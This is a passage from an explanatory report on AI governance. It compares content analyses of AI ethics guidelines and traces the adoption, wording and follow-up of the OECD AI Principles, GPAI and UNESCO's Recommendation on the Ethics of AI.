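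The 22% figure is probably too high, because the study counts efforts to use AI for social ends as well as protections against it. It includes, for example, a South Korean measure on the productivity and safety of the construction industry. Measures to safeguard rights and other public interests made up 12.7% of the total. All 311 measures were plans, and nobody has checked how many of them governments carried out. "Regulation" in the strategies could also mean something other than protection, such as easier immigration for skilled workers.

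The evidence on whether governments used ethics as a brand is patchier. Germany did so openly. Its November 2018 strategy, backed by €3 billion, aimed to make "AI made in Germany" a recognised mark of quality, with responsible development as part of the appeal. Fatima, Desouza and colleagues, in *What Explains Governments Interest in Artificial Intelligence?*, treat national plans in general as signals to outsiders, which may be deliberate or unintentional, and true or false. Brookings' *Analyzing artificial intelligence plans in 34 countries* gives the example of a government that unintentionally sends a false signal by declaring that AI systems will use anonymised public data, which they then fail to do. On this view, a reader should look for commitments that governments would face consequences for breaking. Global Partners Digital (2021), a human-rights organisation, urged governments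 to include such commitments in their strategies, in the form of specific steps and grievance procedures.

The brand explanation fits other cases poorly. Canada launched its strategy without mentioning ethics, and two years later it imposed rules on its own departments through an administrative directive that few foreign investors would read. India sought to distinguish itself through development. In the American order, ethics was meant to reassure the public at home so that people would use the technology. Promising ethical AI could also do little to set a country apart once nearly every strategy did it. Most of the early strategies put growth first and treated ethics as a condition or an aid. That ranking has lasted. Radu (2026), in *Charting the AI Landscape*, compared the strategies of 25 countries issued between 2018 and mid-2025 and found that a pro-innovation approach still dominated.

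## What content analyses of AI ethics documents found

The strategies and principles described so far are a small sample of those published. Companies, trade unions and medical associations were publishing AI principles too. Jessica Fjeld recalled in an interview with the Berkman Klein Center (2020), a research centre at Harvard, that in early 2018 she seemed to hear of a new set every other day. The same vocabulary kept recurring, but she could not tell how similar the documents were. Several research teams tried to find out through content analysis, in which they collected many documents, marked the passages that express a principle, and counted how many documents contained each one. They found the same few words almost everywhere, but whether that amounts to a consensus is still disputed.

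### From documents to counts

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), three researchers at ETH Zurich, conducted one of the earliest large counts of AI ethics documents. No single database of AI guidelines existed, so they started with four web pages that listed some and found 27 usable documents. Google searches for six phrases, such as "AI principles" and "ethical AI", produced 28 more, and the references in those documents led to another 17. They added 12 more by 23 April 2019, for a total of 84. A document qualified if it came from an institution, referred to AI or a related idea in its title or description, expressed a moral preference for some course of action, and was written in English, German, French, Italian or Greek.

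One researcher then attached short labels, called codes, to passages in the documents. Of the 3,457 codes, 1,180 concerned ethical principles, and two researchers sorted these into 11 broader categories. For example, if a company promised "secure, unbiased and explainable" systems, "secure" would count towards non-maleficence (doing no harm), "unbiased" towards justice and fairness, and "explainable" towards transparency. The final figures are the numbers of documents that mention each category, so a one-line promise can count as much as a whole chapter.

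Transparency appeared in 73 of the 84 documents, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Sustainability appeared in 14 and solidarity in six. No principle appeared in all 84. The United States and Britain together issued 34 of the documents. No African or South American country issued any, although international bodies with members from those continents did.

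The choice of categories strongly affects results like these. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2020) found solidarity in half of 22 guidelines, compared with 7% in the Zurich study by Jobin and colleagues. But Hagendorff grouped solidarity with inclusion and social cohesion, while Jobin and colleagues counted inclusion under justice. The samples also differed, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the categories.

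Language also affects which documents a study counts. The largest study, *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023), covered 200 documents from 37 countries, but only those available in English, Portuguese, French, German or Spanish. Eleven came from China, one from India and one from all of Africa. China published more AI research papers than the United States in 2019, so a lack of interest in AI probably does not explain its small share. Corrêa and colleagues also point out that 17 of the African Union's 55 members had data protection and privacy laws, which a search for AI guidelines would miss. The figures for Africa and Asia are therefore weak evidence of which countries had considered AI ethics or had relevant rules.

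### Where the studies agree and differ

In *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, Fjeld, Achten and colleagues (2020) compared 36 prominent documents. They identified 47 principles and grouped them under eight themes: fairness, privacy, accountability, transparency, safety, professional responsibility, human values and human control over the technology. Schiff and colleagues looked for 25 topics in 112 documents. They scored each topic 0 if it was absent, 1 if it was mentioned in passing and 2 if it was discussed properly.

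| Study | Documents | What the researchers counted | Most common | Share covering privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 | 11 principles | Transparency | 56% |
| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 | 8 themes | Fairness and non-discrimination | 97% |
| Hagendorff | 22 | 22 issues | Privacy and fairness (tied) | 82% |
| Schiff and colleagues | 112 | 25 topics, scored 0 to 2 | Social responsibility | Scores only |
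| Corrêa and colleagues | 200 | 17 principles | Transparency | About 69% |

Privacy, fairness, transparency, accountability and safety come near the top in most of these studies, but the percentages vary widely. Privacy appears in just over half the documents in one study and nearly all in another. This is partly because Jobin and colleagues included texts on narrow subjects such as employment and automated driving, while Fjeld and colleagues left out documents about a single application. The difference also helps explain why Fjeld and colleagues found fairness in all 36 of their documents, while Jobin and colleagues found no principle common to all of theirs.

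Schiff and colleagues compared documents by type of issuer because they thought a search for consensus could hide differences. On average, documents from governments and intergovernmental bodies covered 16.6 of the 25 topics, those from non-governmental organisations 15.5, and those from companies 12. About three-quarters of the company documents came from a closed process, such as a small internal committee, and only one in five discussed in any detail how a law applied to AI. Length accounts for some of these differences, since company documents averaged 14 pages and government documents 39. When companies took up a topic, they treated it in about as much depth as other issuers did.

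Companies also tended to emphasise problems that engineers can work on, such as biased algorithms, while non-governmental organisations paid more attention to accountability, misuse and misinformation. In the sample of Corrêa and colleagues, governments most often called for transparency, companies for reliability and civil society groups for fairness. A preprint of that study, Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2022), reports from Fjeld and colleagues' data that 88% of private-sector documents referred to human rights, against 46% of government documents. These percentages represent only seven of eight company documents and six of 13 government documents, but the result is less expected because governments are the ones that can turn rights into law.

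Hagendorff suggests that the most popular principles are those for which technical remedies exist or seem within reach. Software can test a lending model for bias or hide names in a data set, but it can't do much about the low-paid workers who label training data, a subject that only two of the 22 guidelines cover. This explanation fits what Schiff and colleagues found among companies better than it fits governments, given governments' concern with unemployment.

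Researchers can also misread documents. Hagendorff (2019) wrote in an earlier version of the paper that none of the guidelines discussed existential threats, although the sample included the Asilomar principles, one of which is to plan against such risks.

### Binding force and long-term risk

Corrêa and colleagues recorded the documents' dates, legal force and time horizons as well as their principles. Publication peaked in 2018, with 61 of the 200 documents, and 129 came out between 2017 and 2019. They mention three possible causes: the 2016 dispute over COMPAS, an American risk-scoring program; a fatal accident involving an Uber self-driving car in 2018; and the news that year that Cambridge Analytica had used personal data without consent to target political advertising. They did not test these explanations. Most of the sample came from public inventories, so the peak may also partly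 reflect when people were compiling them.

One review of 200 AI ethics documents classed 98% as legally non-binding and found that nine (4.5%) proposed binding rules, such as mandatory requirements or prohibitions. The percentages add up to more than 100% because some documents were counted in both groups. All nine were among the 48 documents issued by governments, and six of the nine came from Canada, Germany and Britain.

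The 98% figure cannot show what share of all rules on AI lacked legal force, because searches for "AI principles" and "AI guidelines" mostly find soft law. The figure of nine out of 48 is more informative, because governments could have proposed law and mostly did not. Similarly, nearly all the national strategies endorsed ethical use, but only a minority concentrated on legislation.

Corrêa and colleagues classed 47% of the documents as concerned with short-term problems such as discrimination and privacy, 52% as mixing short- and long-term concerns, and 2% as concerned mainly with the long term. (Elsewhere they give the last figure as 1.5%, which would be three documents.) The mixed category includes job losses, environmental costs and the need to update schools, as well as autonomous weapons and existential risk, so the 52% figure does not show that half the documents took catastrophic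 risk seriously.

Schiff and colleagues offer a better measure because they coded artificial general intelligence and existential threats as a separate topic. This topic was among the least discussed of the 25, and the documents that discussed it mostly described such threats as uncertain or unrealistic.

These headline figures are the same in the 2022 preprint and the 2023 journal article. However, the share of documents offering practical tools for applying their principles, such as questionnaires or software for reducing bias, is 27% in the preprint and 2% in the journal article, which does not explain the change. The researchers published their data, so others can recount, but neither figure is safe to use until someone does.

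### Two definitions of transparency

Even when many documents call for transparency, the specific demands can differ greatly. Corrêa and colleagues quote one definition of transparency from the research institute of Tencent, a Chinese internet company, and another from the accounting and consulting firm PwC.

| | Tencent's definition | PwC's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the refusal | The bank explains "when appropriate" | The bank reveals the reasoning behind every decision |
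| The model and its data | The bank tells users about the system's purpose, function, limits and impact | People can examine the model and explore its training data |
| Checks | An audit of the algorithm, by an unnamed auditor | No audit |
| Who gets an explanation | Users, with a "right to know" | Everyone with a stake, in versions suited to regulators, data scientists, business sponsors and consumers |

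The bank could meet Tencent's definition by publishing a general description of its system and arranging an audit, and it could decide for itself that this refusal needs no explanation. PwC's definition would not require an audit, but the bank would have to record reasons for every decision and open up its training data. If those data include the records of past borrowers, the bank might then break its own promise of privacy. In the 2022 preprint, Corrêa and colleagues noted that Tencent's text implies a duty to explain, while PwC's mentions neither a right nor a duty, but they counted each document once for transparency.

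Jobin and colleagues found a similar spread across their 84 documents. Some called for developers to disclose source code, while others called for disclosure of a system's limitations, its use of data, or the money invested in it. Data protection offices and non-profits were the main advocates of audits, while companies mostly proposed technical solutions. Interpretations of other principles vary as much. Corrêa and colleagues note that an Internet Society paper linked fairness to economic opportunity for all, while principles from New Zealand defined it as not causing unjust harm. Most documents made developers accountable for AI systems, but some extended accountability to users or to the algorithms themselves.

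### Shared words and real agreement

The convergence appears to be real. Researchers using different categories and samples of between 22 and 200 documents arrived at similar lists, so one team's odd choice of categories could not explain all of the agreement. Schiff and colleagues found the leading topics prominent among governments, companies and non-governmental organisations. In *AI Ethics Guidelines*, a study of 116 documents for the Council of Europe, Ienca and Vayena (2020) reported that privacy and fairness varied least between the Council's members, its observer states and the rest of the world.

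Agreement on general words can also be useful. Ienca and Vayena saw the five leading principles as areas where binding rules might be needed, provided that policymakers first settled what the words meant. The philosopher Elizabeth Seger, cited in Corrêa and colleagues' preprint, argues that principles are a valuable starting point for discussions about regulation. The Atlantic Council (2021), an American think tank, illustrates the problem with a precedent from medicine, where the general idea of respect for patients became a working rule of informed consent that specifies what a doctor must disclose. Critics can also quote a shared list against those who signed it, as dissidents did with the Helsinki Final Act.

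The first objection is that many of the documents are not independent of each other. The Zurich sample and Hagendorff's both include two versions of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* as separate documents. Both also include the guidelines of the EU expert group, which had named the IEEE text as a major inspiration. Hagendorff's 22 guidelines include four annual reports from the AI Now Institute and a framework that synthesised earlier principles. An organisation that borrows a list may sincerely agree with it, but counting the list again adds little evidence that people reached the same view separately.

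The analyses also overlap. Schiff and colleagues checked their collection against the Zurich sample, Ienca and Vayena drew on both that sample and Fjeld's, and Corrêa and colleagues took their initial list of principles from earlier studies. The five similar results are therefore weaker confirmation than five independent results would be. None of the analyses traced which ethics documents took wording from others, so the extent of copying is unknown. A researcher could investigate it by comparing dated drafts and citations.

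Vagueness is the more serious objection, and it would apply even if every drafter had worked alone. Counting principles does not show which one should take priority when two conflict. Jobin and colleagues note that developers may need larger and more varied data sets to reduce bias, while privacy calls for giving people more control over their data. A company and a regulator could both endorse fairness and privacy and still disagree about every such case. The counts also do not show who would decide. Schiff and colleagues considered recording whether each document proposed a way to monitor compliance, inside or outside the organisation, but found such proposals overwhelmingly absent. On Abbott and colleagues' three scales, the documents were low on obligation and delegation, and counting shared words does not measure the third, precision.

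By 2019, organisations in rich countries largely agreed on which subjects an AI ethics document should cover, but not on what anyone had to do about them. Ienca and Vayena found "sharp disagreement" on how to interpret the principles and put them into practice, and expected this to become a public dispute once governments tried to write binding rules.

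## The OECD AI Principles and the Global Partnership on AI

In May 2019 governments agreed on their own AI principles at the OECD, where Japan had been pressing for guidelines since 2016. The OECD's governing Council adopted the principles as a recommendation, which is not legally binding, rather than as a "decision", which would have bound every member that did not abstain. The *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first intergovernmental standard on AI, and its definition of an AI system later entered binding law.

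### From expert group to adopted text

In May 2018, the OECD's committee on the digital economy agreed to form an expert group to work out what the principles should cover, so that the committee could draft a recommendation in 2019. The group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. Governments were closely involved. The group's chair, the South Korean vice-minister Wonki Min, also chaired the committee that would receive its work, and 33 of the 55 members on the OECD's list belonged to national delegations or the European Commission. Russia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates took part without being OECD members, and the Emirates' AI ministry hosted one meeting. China had nobody on the list. The invited experts included Verity Harding of DeepMind and Jack Clark of OpenAI, an American AI laboratory.

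Governments then took control of the wording through the committee, which wrote a draft based on the experts' document, consulted other OECD bodies, and approved the result at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March 2019. Ministers adopted it in Paris on 22 May, a year after the committee had started the work. All 36 OECD members signed up, as did Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. In its press release, the OECD (2019) acknowledged that the principles are not legally binding but cited its privacy guidelines as a precedent. Those guidelines limit the collection and use of personal data, and they underlie many privacy laws in the United States, Europe and Asia.

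### Ten principles and their qualifying words

The Recommendation contains five principles for everyone involved with AI, followed by five recommendations for governments. People usually call all ten the OECD AI Principles.

| Principles for everyone involved with AI | Recommendations for governments |
|---|---|
| Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Invest in AI research and development |
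| Human-centred values and fairness | Foster a digital ecosystem for AI, including data and computing infrastructure |
| Transparency and explainability | Shape a policy environment that helps AI move from research into use |
| Robustness, security and safety | Build people's skills and prepare for changes in the labour market |
| Accountability | Cooperate internationally, including on technical standards |

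The left-hand column resembles the lists that researchers repeatedly found in other ethics documents, while the right-hand column looks more like a national AI strategy, with funding for research, training and data.

The transparency principle shows how much the text leaves open. In the current wording, which governments revised in 2024, the organisations and individuals that build or operate AI should provide "meaningful" information suited to the context and the state of the art. They should help people understand AI systems in general, tell people when they are dealing with one, and give anyone harmed by a system enough information to challenge its output. They should explain the data and logic behind a particular result only "where feasible and useful".

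Suppose a bank's software refuses someone a loan. One state could require banks by law to name the main factors behind every refusal. Another could decide that individual explanations are not feasible for complex models, and publish a voluntary guide suggesting that banks describe their software on a website. Both could truthfully report that they were implementing the principle, but the applicant would learn the reasons only in the first. The Recommendation does not appoint anyone to decide what is meaningful, feasible or useful. The principles on human rights and accountability also refer to the context and the state of the art.

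Such wording is defensible because a text for dozens of legal systems can't contain detailed banking rules, and requiring explanations that no known method can produce would make little sense. But the qualifiers also appear in the recommendations to governments, where technical limits matter less. The recommendation closest to a call for regulation is that governments should "review and adapt, as appropriate" their regulatory frameworks, and its stated purpose is to encourage innovation and competition in trustworthy AI. A government could follow this recommendation by reviewing its laws and changing nothing. Governments also need only "consider" long-term investment in research.

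### What adherents have to do

In practice, adherence mostly means that the OECD asks a government for information. Twice a year its staff invite national contacts to report new AI policies, with details such as budgets and target groups. The answers go into a public database on the OECD's AI Policy Observatory, a website launched in February 2020. In a report to its Council, the OECD (2024) counted 1,020 policy initiatives from 70 jurisdictions in the database in January 2024. Only 46 states had adhered by then, so a government could take part in the survey without adhering.

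In 2026 the OECD published an index comparing how its members carry out the Recommendation. Its five components follow the recommendations to governments rather than the principles on values, and it does not yet cover adherents outside the OECD. The OECD says the index is "not intended as a country ranking". The Council also receives a periodic report on implementation. The first was due within five years, and after the next one, reports may be up to ten years apart. Adherents face no inspections or penalties, and the loan applicant could not take a complaint to the OECD.

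The 2024 report concluded that adherents were implementing the Recommendation, based mainly on the amount of activity that governments themselves reported, including 41 national strategies. This is weak evidence of influence, since Canada, Japan, Germany and others had strategies before the Recommendation existed. Governments' explicit use of the text is better evidence. South Korea, Italy, Lithuania and Türkiye drew on it in their strategies, and Denmark and Ireland put the principles into public-sector guidelines.

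Adherents expressed less satisfaction in their replies to a questionnaire the OECD sent them in December 2023. Some had trouble turning the general principles into practical measures, and some asked for a way to monitor and report on progress, which suggests they did not think the existing survey provided one. Several said the principles were useful against the risks of AI but insufficient without further measures such as regulation.

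The number of adherents rose from 42 in May 2019 to 46 by July 2021, according to *AI Watch*, a guide to AI regulation by the law firm White & Case, and has hardly changed since. The OECD gives the figure as 47 in 2026, with the addition of Saudi Arabia, which joined in June 2025. Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation on AI* (2025) counted the country among ten adherents from outside the OECD, one more than the OECD's total implies.

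### The G20 version and China

In June 2019 the principles reached a wider group. Japan, whose minister had failed to get eight AI principles into a G7 declaration three years earlier, was hosting that year's summit of the G20 in Osaka. The G20 brings together the largest rich and developing economies, including China, India and Russia. Its leaders welcomed a set of "G20 AI Principles" drawn from the OECD text. (The OECD has also described the leaders as having "endorsed" them, which is a stronger word in diplomacy.)

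China therefore accepted the principles as a member of the G20, but it has never adhered to the Recommendation. The G20 version kept the OECD's phrase on respect for "the rule of law, human rights and democratic values", which Chinese and American leaders both accepted. This committed them to little, because no G20 body would ask them how they interpreted the phrase or what they had done about it. On Abbott and colleagues' scales, the G20 principles are about as precise as the OECD's and score even lower on delegation, because they lack the OECD's standing committee and its reports.

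It is harder to say why China stopped there. Its political system is not a sufficient explanation, because Egypt and Saudi Arabia have both adhered. China may have accepted the words but not the OECD's role in following them up, since the organisation's members are mostly rich democracies that wrote the text and control its revision, but this is only a guess. China's acceptance does show that by mid-2019 the major powers no longer disagreed over the wording, though it was still unclear whether any of them would let others judge their conduct by it.

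### The Global Partnership on AI

Canada and France wanted an institution as well as written principles. In December 2018, near the end of Canada's G7 presidency, they announced plans for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI* (Simonite, 2020) recounts that they modelled it on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate research and helped establish a consensus on it. France took over the G7 presidency in 2019 and kept pushing the project, which became the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI). By the end of that year, every G7 member except the United States supported it.

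Lynne Parker, the deputy chief technology officer of the United States, told WIRED that the group "could be too heavy-handed" and that it would be unethical to hold AI back so far that nobody wanted to use it. She also thought it would duplicate the OECD's work. The proposed body could not bind states or regulate companies, so her first objection is odd at face value. The US government seems to have feared that a standing panel of experts might make caution the respectable position, much as the climate panel had done for cutting emissions. Cédric O, the French digital minister, answered that without common rules democracies might end up with the Chinese model, in which the state uses AI to control the population.

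The United States, then chair of the G7, joined at a meeting of the group's technology ministers on 28 May 2020. Its chief technology officer, Michael Kratsios, gave two reasons, according to Global Government Forum's *US abandons boycott of global AI partnership* (2020). He said that Chinese companies were trying to shape UN standards on facial recognition and surveillance, and that American negotiators had "worked very hard" to make clear that GPAI would not set standards or make policy. The White House's opinion article *Artificial Intelligence Can Serve Democracy* (2020), published the day before the meeting, focused on China and presented GPAI as a project of democracies. GPAI's narrower remit probably mattered at least as much as China, because it removed most of what the White House had objected to. China's use of AI for surveillance was not new in 2020, and O had been making the argument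 about China to Washington for months.

GPAI started work in June 2020 with 15 founding members, including India, Mexico, Singapore and the EU, and a secretariat at the OECD. It produced research reports and pilot projects rather than a regular assessment of the science. Its experts worked in groups on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation. In 2023, some of them proposed that developers should release a powerful text-generating model only if they also supplied a reliable way to detect its output. Governments were free to ignore such proposals. The original idea of a scientific panel returned at the UN, which agreed in 2024 to create one, as Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* notes.

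In July 2024, at a summit in New Delhi, GPAI and the OECD merged their work on AI under the GPAI name. The merger partly supports Parker's complaint about duplication, although France and Canada had always intended the two to complement each other. The merged body had 44 member countries, not counting the EU, and grew to 46 when Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026. China is not a member.

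The merger also gave adherence to the Recommendation a practical use. According to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, new members must adhere, show that they promote responsible AI, be able to nominate experts, pay €20,000 a year, and have the unanimous agreement of existing members. Saudi Arabia adhered eight months before it joined. India, a founding member, was not among the 46 adherents that the OECD listed in December 2023.

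### A definition that entered the law

The Recommendation influenced law most clearly through its definition of an AI system. An AI law needs a definition to settle which products it covers, because "AI" has no agreed scientific boundary. The expert group had assigned the question "What is AI?" to a subgroup, and the 2019 text included a definition. By 2023 parts of it no longer fitted the technology, and the Council adopted a new version on 8 November that year.

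| | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | People define them | They may be "explicit or implicit" |
| How the system works | Not described | It infers from its input how to generate outputs |
| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | The same, plus "content" |
| What the outputs influence | "Real or virtual" environments | "Physical or virtual" environments |
| Differences between systems | Levels of autonomy | Levels of autonomy, and of adaptiveness after deployment |

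Chatbots show why the changes mattered. Most people would not call an essay written by a chatbot a prediction, a recommendation or a decision. The chatbot's developers also did not write down an objective for each kind of answer it gives, because much of its behaviour comes from patterns in the training data. A company could have argued that such a program fell outside the 2019 wording, but the new wording makes that argument much harder.

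The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI both adopted the updated definition, according to the OECD's 2024 report. When EU negotiators reached a deal on the Act in December 2023, a month after the revision, the Council of the EU said that following the OECD's approach would help distinguish AI from simpler software. Other international processes also influenced the OECD's definition. The OECD replaced "real" with "physical" partly to match them, and it revised the definition while European lawmakers were still negotiating theirs.

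States could borrow the definition more easily than the principles because it is fairly precise and accepting it commits a government to almost nothing. A shared definition also helps a company that sells the same hiring software in several countries, since it can apply roughly the same test in each to find out whether the local AI rules cover it. Its duties still depend on local law. The AI Act imposes detailed legal duties, but a country that has only adhered to the Recommendation may impose no AI-specific duties on the same software, even though it counts as AI there.

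## UNESCO's Recommendation and the participation of developing countries

UNESCO had 193 member states, so unlike the OECD it could put a text on AI before almost every government at once. Each member has one vote in UNESCO's General Conference. In November 2019, six months after the OECD adopted its Recommendation, the conference asked UNESCO's director-general to prepare a recommendation on the ethics of AI. The conference adopted it on 23 November 2021. It was the first set of AI norms that governments had agreed worldwide, although the United States was not a member at the time.

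### From expert draft to negotiation

In March 2020, the director-general, Audrey Azoulay, appointed 24 independent experts from every region. They worked online because of the pandemic and had a first version by early May. UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) describes the consultation that followed: an online survey with more than 800 responses, regional meetings with more than 500 participants, and public workshops with about 500, which the Montreal team helped to run. UNESCO counted 50,000 comments, an average of nearly 30 for each response or participant, so the total is better evidence of how closely people read the draft than of how many read it.

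Governments then took over, as they had at the OECD. UNESCO sent them a revised draft in September 2020, and 48 member states, a quarter of the total, sent back written comments. Negotiators met online for a week in April 2021 and another in June. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting of Experts* (2021) reports that about 300 people attended, representing 102 member states. The other 91 member states took no part in the sessions but are among the 193 that adopted the text.

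In the first week the negotiators got through only a small part of the draft. Adam Al Mulla of Kuwait, who chaired the talks, persuaded them to discuss only substantive amendments and to hold extra meetings before June. Over three weeks, 130 experts from 70 countries spent more than 40 hours on over 300 proposed amendments. These meetings could not make decisions, but the full session in June approved most of what the experts proposed, one paragraph at a time.

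### What the states disagreed about

Delegations could ask the rapporteur to record their objections. Russia and Iran did so most often, but they were not alone.

| State | What it wanted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | A statement that governments apply the text "on a voluntary basis" | Added |
| Russia | UNESCO's assessments of states only "upon request" | Not added, but UNESCO would work only with "interested" states |
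| Russia | "Gender equality" instead of "gender diversity", or a mention of boys and men | Rejected |
| Russia and Iran | No reference to the "precedence of human rights" | Rejected |
| Iran | Protection against "unilateral coercive measures", meaning sanctions | Rejected, but the preamble gained a mention of multilateralism |
| Iran and others | Recognition of the right to development | The preamble cites the UN declaration on it |
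| Singapore | Clarity on who would receive code or data that companies share | Wording unchanged, concern recorded |
| Japan | No final position on whether AI systems could have legal personality | The text still opposes it |

Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describes Russia and Iran as consistently trying to obstruct the talks. In this account, they and some other countries wanted each state to regulate AI as it saw fit, while mostly Western governments wanted stronger international cooperation. The rapporteur's record fits that description but also shows that Russia and Iran won little. Several delegations accepted the phrase "on a voluntary basis" because they thought it was already implied, and others later cited it as a reason not to weaken the language on companies.

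The wording changed in other ways between the experts' draft of September 2020 and the adopted text, UNESCO (2021). In the draft, people had a "right to be aware" when an algorithm was behind a decision. Negotiators removed the word "right", so people now "should be fully informed". They also changed the most technologically advanced countries' "obligation" of solidarity with the least advanced to a "responsibility". The adopted text omits a paragraph in which the experts called for states to develop an international legal framework for cooperation on AI, with special attention to poorer countries.

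Other parts of the text became stronger. The draft reserved the final decision for a human only in matters of life and death. Global Partners Digital's *UNESCO's Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021) criticised this as far too narrow, citing criminal sentencing as an omission. The final version extends this to decisions whose effects are irreversible or hard to reverse, which arguably include prison sentences. It also adds that AI should not be used where its environmental harm is disproportionate.

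### What it adds to the OECD text

The Recommendation has 141 numbered paragraphs and sets out four values, ten principles and eleven policy areas. Some of it overlaps with the OECD's principles but is more precise. For example, if software refuses a bank customer a loan, the OECD text calls for an explanation only "where feasible and useful". The UNESCO text says people should be able to learn the reasons for a decision that affects their rights and freedoms, and to put their case to a named member of staff who can correct it. The customer would still have to show that the refusal affected a right, and would have no court or UNESCO office to turn to if the bank ignored the request.

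Much of the rest of UNESCO's Recommendation has no counterpart in the OECD's ten principles. *The Gender Code* (2025) finds that UNESCO puts gender at the forefront of AI policy, unlike the OECD and the G20. Under the Recommendation, governments should set aside public money for programmes that bring women and girls into the field and include a gender action plan in their digital policies. They should also assess the environmental impact of AI systems, including their carbon footprint, their energy use and the mining of raw materials for the hardware. The chapter on culture covers the effect of automated translation and voice assistants on endangered languages.

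Several of the Recommendation's provisions would matter most to countries that import AI. Under the Recommendation, a company based in a country with ethical standards for AI should keep to them when it sells to a country without any, while obeying local law. A European firm selling hiring software in such a country, for instance, should not drop the bias checks it runs at home. Governments should also help poorer states take part in international talks on AI by paying their costs, reserving places for each region or making it easier for their experts to travel.

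Global Partners Digital thought the draft covered too much. It contained around 100 recommendations to governments with no order of priority, so impact assessments had no more prominence than advice on how museums might use AI. The group also worried that a text about "ethics" would let governments sidestep human-rights law, which already covers discrimination and privacy. Negotiators partly met the second objection by insisting that human-rights law ranks above ethical principles. The final text is still long, and its detail is uneven. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* points out that governments and businesses are told to take "appropriate measures" to monitor AI systems but are given no guidance on what would be appropriate.

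### Social scoring and mass surveillance

The Recommendation's best-known sentence is that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". Social scoring usually means rating people on their behaviour or character and treating them better or worse as a result. The sentence was not in the experts' 2020 draft, but it appears in UNESCO's *Draft Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (2021), the version that negotiators approved on 25 June 2021. The rapporteur did not record who proposed it or any argument about it.

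The Recommendation uses "should not" for both practices, and states apply it voluntarily, so UN News (2021) overstated its force in reporting that it "explicitly bans" them. Some of the states that accepted it were surveilling their populations on a very large scale. South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm* cited a count by the research firm Comparitech that put 16 of the world's 20 most heavily surveilled cities in China. VentureBeat described contracts showing that officials in one Chinese city, Zhoukou, spent as much on surveillance as on education. Inter Press Service's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) noted that several members were known to use the technology against minorities and dissidents. UNESCO officials admitted to "difficult conversations" but did not say with whom.

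The most likely explanation for their acceptance is that the Recommendation defines neither term. A government that connects a city's cameras to face-recognition software can describe the system as a search for suspects and missing children, and therefore not "mass" surveillance, even though the cameras record everyone who walks past. Nobody has the authority to rule that the government is wrong. Democracies can use the same argument. Britain also accepted the text, and its government has long denied that its bulk interception of communications amounts to mass surveillance.

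*Global AI Ethics*, a 2019 review, found that China had no unified national "social credit score", only a patchwork of local trials and measures to enforce existing laws. On that description, a Chinese official could also endorse the sentence on social scoring while denying that it applied to anything China did.

Other features of the text and the procedure made acceptance easier. One paragraph confirms that states may regulate data generated in or passing through their territory, although it ties this power to privacy and human rights. The General Conference adopted the Recommendation by acclamation, so no government had to vote for it, whereas a government that objected to the sentence on social scoring would have had to defend the practice in public. Natorski (2024) argues in *Compromise in multilateral negotiations and the global regulation of artificial intelligence* that states with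 opposed views could accept the agreement as a whole because it mixed their principles and was ambiguous where they clashed.

VentureBeat wrote that the Recommendation was unlikely to change China's course. Gabriela Ramos, the UNESCO official in charge of it, seems to have had other hopes. She told Politico that the Recommendation was a code to change the AI industry's business model "more than anything".

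### Follow-up, and the absence of the United States

UNESCO's constitution requires members to submit a recommendation to their competent national authorities within a year and to report to UNESCO on what they have done about it. These duties are only procedural, so a government can meet the reporting duty by reporting that it has done nothing.

UNESCO also promised two tools, which it published in 2023. One, a readiness assessment, examines a country's laws, infrastructure, economy, education and research to find what the country still needs to carry out the Recommendation. More than 60 countries had started or finished one by 2025, by UNESCO's count. Chile was among the first to finish, and it revised its national AI policy in 2024. The assessments are voluntary and look for gaps in preparation, so they are poorly suited to detecting states that have the laws but ignore them.

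The other tool, the ethical impact assessment, is for individual systems. Before a ministry buys software to screen benefit claims, for example, it would work out whom the software could harm, how to reduce the harm and who would monitor the results. Canada had already imposed a similar procedure on its federal departments in 2019. The Recommendation encourages every government to adopt such a procedure by regulation.

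The United States, home to the leading AI companies, was outside UNESCO throughout the process. It had left at the end of 2018, under President Trump, and attended the 2021 negotiations only as an observer. It returned in July 2023, after members approved its proposal to rejoin by 132 votes to 10. Hayley Wong reported in the South China Morning Post that China was among the ten and warned Washington against creating "confrontation and division". Two years later, the second Trump administration announced that the United States would leave again at the end of December 2026, after which UNESCO will no longer have standing to ask it for reports.

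### Who took part between 2016 and 2023

The Recommendation's preamble describes low- and middle-income countries as "underrepresented in the AI ethics debate". The content analyses of published principles had found the same imbalance, but membership of the main forums is easier to check.

| Forum, late 2023 | Size | African members | Latin American and Caribbean members |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 | 7 states and the EU | None | None |
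| OECD | 38 | None | Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Mexico |
| Adherents to the OECD Recommendation | 46 | Egypt | The same four, with Argentina, Brazil and Peru |
| Global Partnership on AI | 28 states and the EU | Senegal | Argentina, Brazil, Mexico |
| UNESCO | 194 | 54 | 33 |

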